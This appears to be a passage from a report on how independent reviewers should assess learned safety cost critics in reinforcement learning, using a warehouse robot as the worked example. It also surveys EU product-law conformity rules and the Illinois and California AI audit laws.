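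The example has no separate cost estimator because the penalties are part of the reward. AMLAS-RL requires developers to record the cost function if they use one, but none of its six stages includes a check of a learned cost estimator, so a developer could complete them all without comparing any cost estimates with outcomes. The fifth stage would be the natural place to add that comparison.

If a developer cites another standard, such as UL 4600 for autonomous products or ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, a reviewer should find out which edition and clause the developer applied to the estimator, because a claim that a whole vehicle meets a standard doesn't show that anyone tested its cost critic.

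### A review of the warehouse robot

Suppose the developer of the warehouse robot claims that the probability of contact with a person is at most 1 percent in any one-minute run. The robot uses its cost critic to block dangerous actions. The review has six steps:

| Step | Evidence required | A reason to refuse approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and operating conditions | Software versions, cut-off, speed, loads, lighting, floors | The claim covers "normal operation" without defining it |
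| 2. Audit the cost definition and labels | Cost code, labelling rules, raw recordings | Contact with the robot's forks has no cost |
| 3. Test the critic on unseen data | Scores for cases that the reviewer selects | The critic misses too many dangers in one condition |
| 4. Test the policy separately | Rollouts with and without the critic's filter | The robot has more collisions than the plan allows |
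| 5. Record failures | Full runs, scores and all earlier attempts | The developer trained on failed cases, then reused them as tests |
| 6. State what voids the result | A list of changes that require a new review | The developer updates the critic without telling anyone |

The reviewer first settles the claim and the conditions it covers, so that the developer can't narrow it later. If a robot hits someone in a dim aisle and the conditions don't mention lighting, the developer can argue that the claim never covered dim aisles. The reviewer also writes down the pass marks before seeing any results.

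The reviewer audits the labels by watching a random sample of recordings. Suppose 200 one-minute recordings are labeled zero cost, but the video shows four contacts that the bumper sensor missed. That suggests a contact rate of about 2 percent, twice the claimed limit. Four cases are too few to disprove the claim, but they show that the critic learned from data that marked real contacts as safe. The reviewer can refuse approval without testing the critic, because a test against the same sensor would repeat the error.

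For the third step, the developer freezes the critic's weights before the reviewer selects the test cases. The reviewer records each score before running the rollout, then compares scores with outcomes separately for each operating condition. Suppose the plan allows the critic to miss 10 percent of dangerous cases:

| | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lit aisles | 270 | 8 (3%) |
| Dark aisles | 30 | 12 (40%) |
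| All | 300 | 20 (7%) |

The critic passes on average but fails in dark aisles. The developer can retrain it and apply again, or limit the claim to lit aisles and make the robot stop when the lights go out. The second option needs its own test because it depends on the robot's light sensor.

The policy test can miss the same problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk of contact is at most 1 percent, the reviewer needs 299 independent runs without a contact. If the robot spends 2 percent of its time in dark aisles, only about six of those runs will take place there. The critic's failure in the third step therefore still matters, even if no run ends in a contact.

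The reviewer should repeat the policy test in a simulator with the critic's filter switched off. If the robot stays safe, its safety doesn't depend much on the critic under those conditions. If collisions rise from zero to 20 in 299 runs, the critic is preventing most of the harm, so its errors matter a great deal.

When a test run fails, the reviewer keeps the whole sequence of states, as Imrie and colleagues recommend for failures after deployment. If the critic's score stayed low until the collision, the critic missed the danger. If the score rose above the cut-off and the robot continued anyway, the fault is probably in the filter or the brakes. The developer's logs should also include the number of earlier versions that failed, because repeated attempts make it easier to pass by luck.

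The approval should name the changes that end it, such as new model weights, a different cut-off, a new camera or heavier loads. A new policy also voids the critic's test, even if the critic is unchanged. Some changes happen gradually, so the approval needs limits that staff can measure. For example, it could lapse if worn brakes increase the stopping distance by more than 10 percent.

### European product law

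The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the Act's requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, so as of late 2026 developers don't yet have to meet them. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The regulation also revised the definition of a "safety component". It covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. A critic that blocks a robot's dangerous actions appears to fit. A critic that the developer discards after training probably doesn't, because it isn't part of the finished product, even though its errors may have made the policy unsafe. The policy could still qualify, since its failure could injure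 someone.

A warehouse robot will mostly fall under a separate law, the Machinery Regulation. The 2026 changes require the European Commission to add AI requirements to that law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, explains that a manufacturer in principle won't need both an AI Act assessment of the safety component and a separate assessment of the complete machine.

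The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for six product categories. According to the European Parliament's summary, one category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists a related category for machines with such systems built in, where the assessment covers only those systems.

A critic with frozen weights doesn't obviously count as "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) interprets the term to include behaviour that a system learned only during training. If that is right, the warehouse robot's critic needs an outside assessor. But Intertek's view isn't an official ruling, and testing companies benefit from a broad interpretation.

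For some other products, including medical devices, the AI requirements become part of the existing product assessment. Where the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products, they can still do so if they apply official standards that cover all the AI requirements. The standards may then determine how closely anyone examines a cost estimator. Delays in preparing these standards were one reason for postponing the rules.

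The regulation also lists codes for the kinds of AI an assessor is qualified to examine. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, which seems the closest match for reinforcement learning. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

A system can also keep its legal approval after the tests behind its technical approval stop applying. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Moving a robot to a warehouse with wet floors doesn't change its design, but it could make every earlier test of its critic irrelevant.

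### Audits of procedures in Illinois and California

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law concerns frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI systems, so it wouldn't cover a typical maker of warehouse robots.

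The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Such an audit covers procedures and does not provide technical certification of an estimator.

A developer can follow its safety plan even when its cost model accepts many harmful replies. Suppose the plan requires staff to check 500 accepted replies before each release but sets no limit on how many can be harmful. If the staff find 50 harmful replies and file a report, the developer has followed the plan. A technical certificate would instead give a measured error rate for a named version of the model under stated conditions, and the certifier would refuse to issue it if the rate was too high.

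Procedure audits can reveal problems that a test of the final cost model would miss. An auditor who reads the records may find that staff skipped a test, deleted failures or submitted ten versions until one passed.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing and keeping audit results. Rewind 93.5, a local news outlet, reports that amendments clarified who may act as an auditor and how to protect confidential information. The start date is less clear, because Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Rewind 93.5 reported before the signing that lawmakers had moved the date to 2028. Federal rules could later replace some duties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency must identify equivalent or stricter federal requirements, including those for audits.

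California has focused on the auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills in September 2026. Senate Bill 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to a CalMatters summary, a June version of AB 1405 gave the state until 1 January 2029 to set up the registry. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an earlier draft prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorised disclosure.

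Registration may give some assurance that an auditor is independent, but it doesn't show that the auditor has the technical skill for the review. An honest accountant may be well qualified to check whether a company followed its procedures but unable to judge a cost critic. A developer that hires a registered auditor for a technical review should therefore also publish the auditor's relevant experience.

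Independence also depends on the contract. An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to approve a weak estimator, and one who helped design it would be judging their own work. Casper and colleagues point to US financial auditing, where federal law restricts conflicts of interest and registered auditors must follow common standards. For the warehouse robot, the developer could pay the full fee before testing starts and waive any right to block publication of a failed result.
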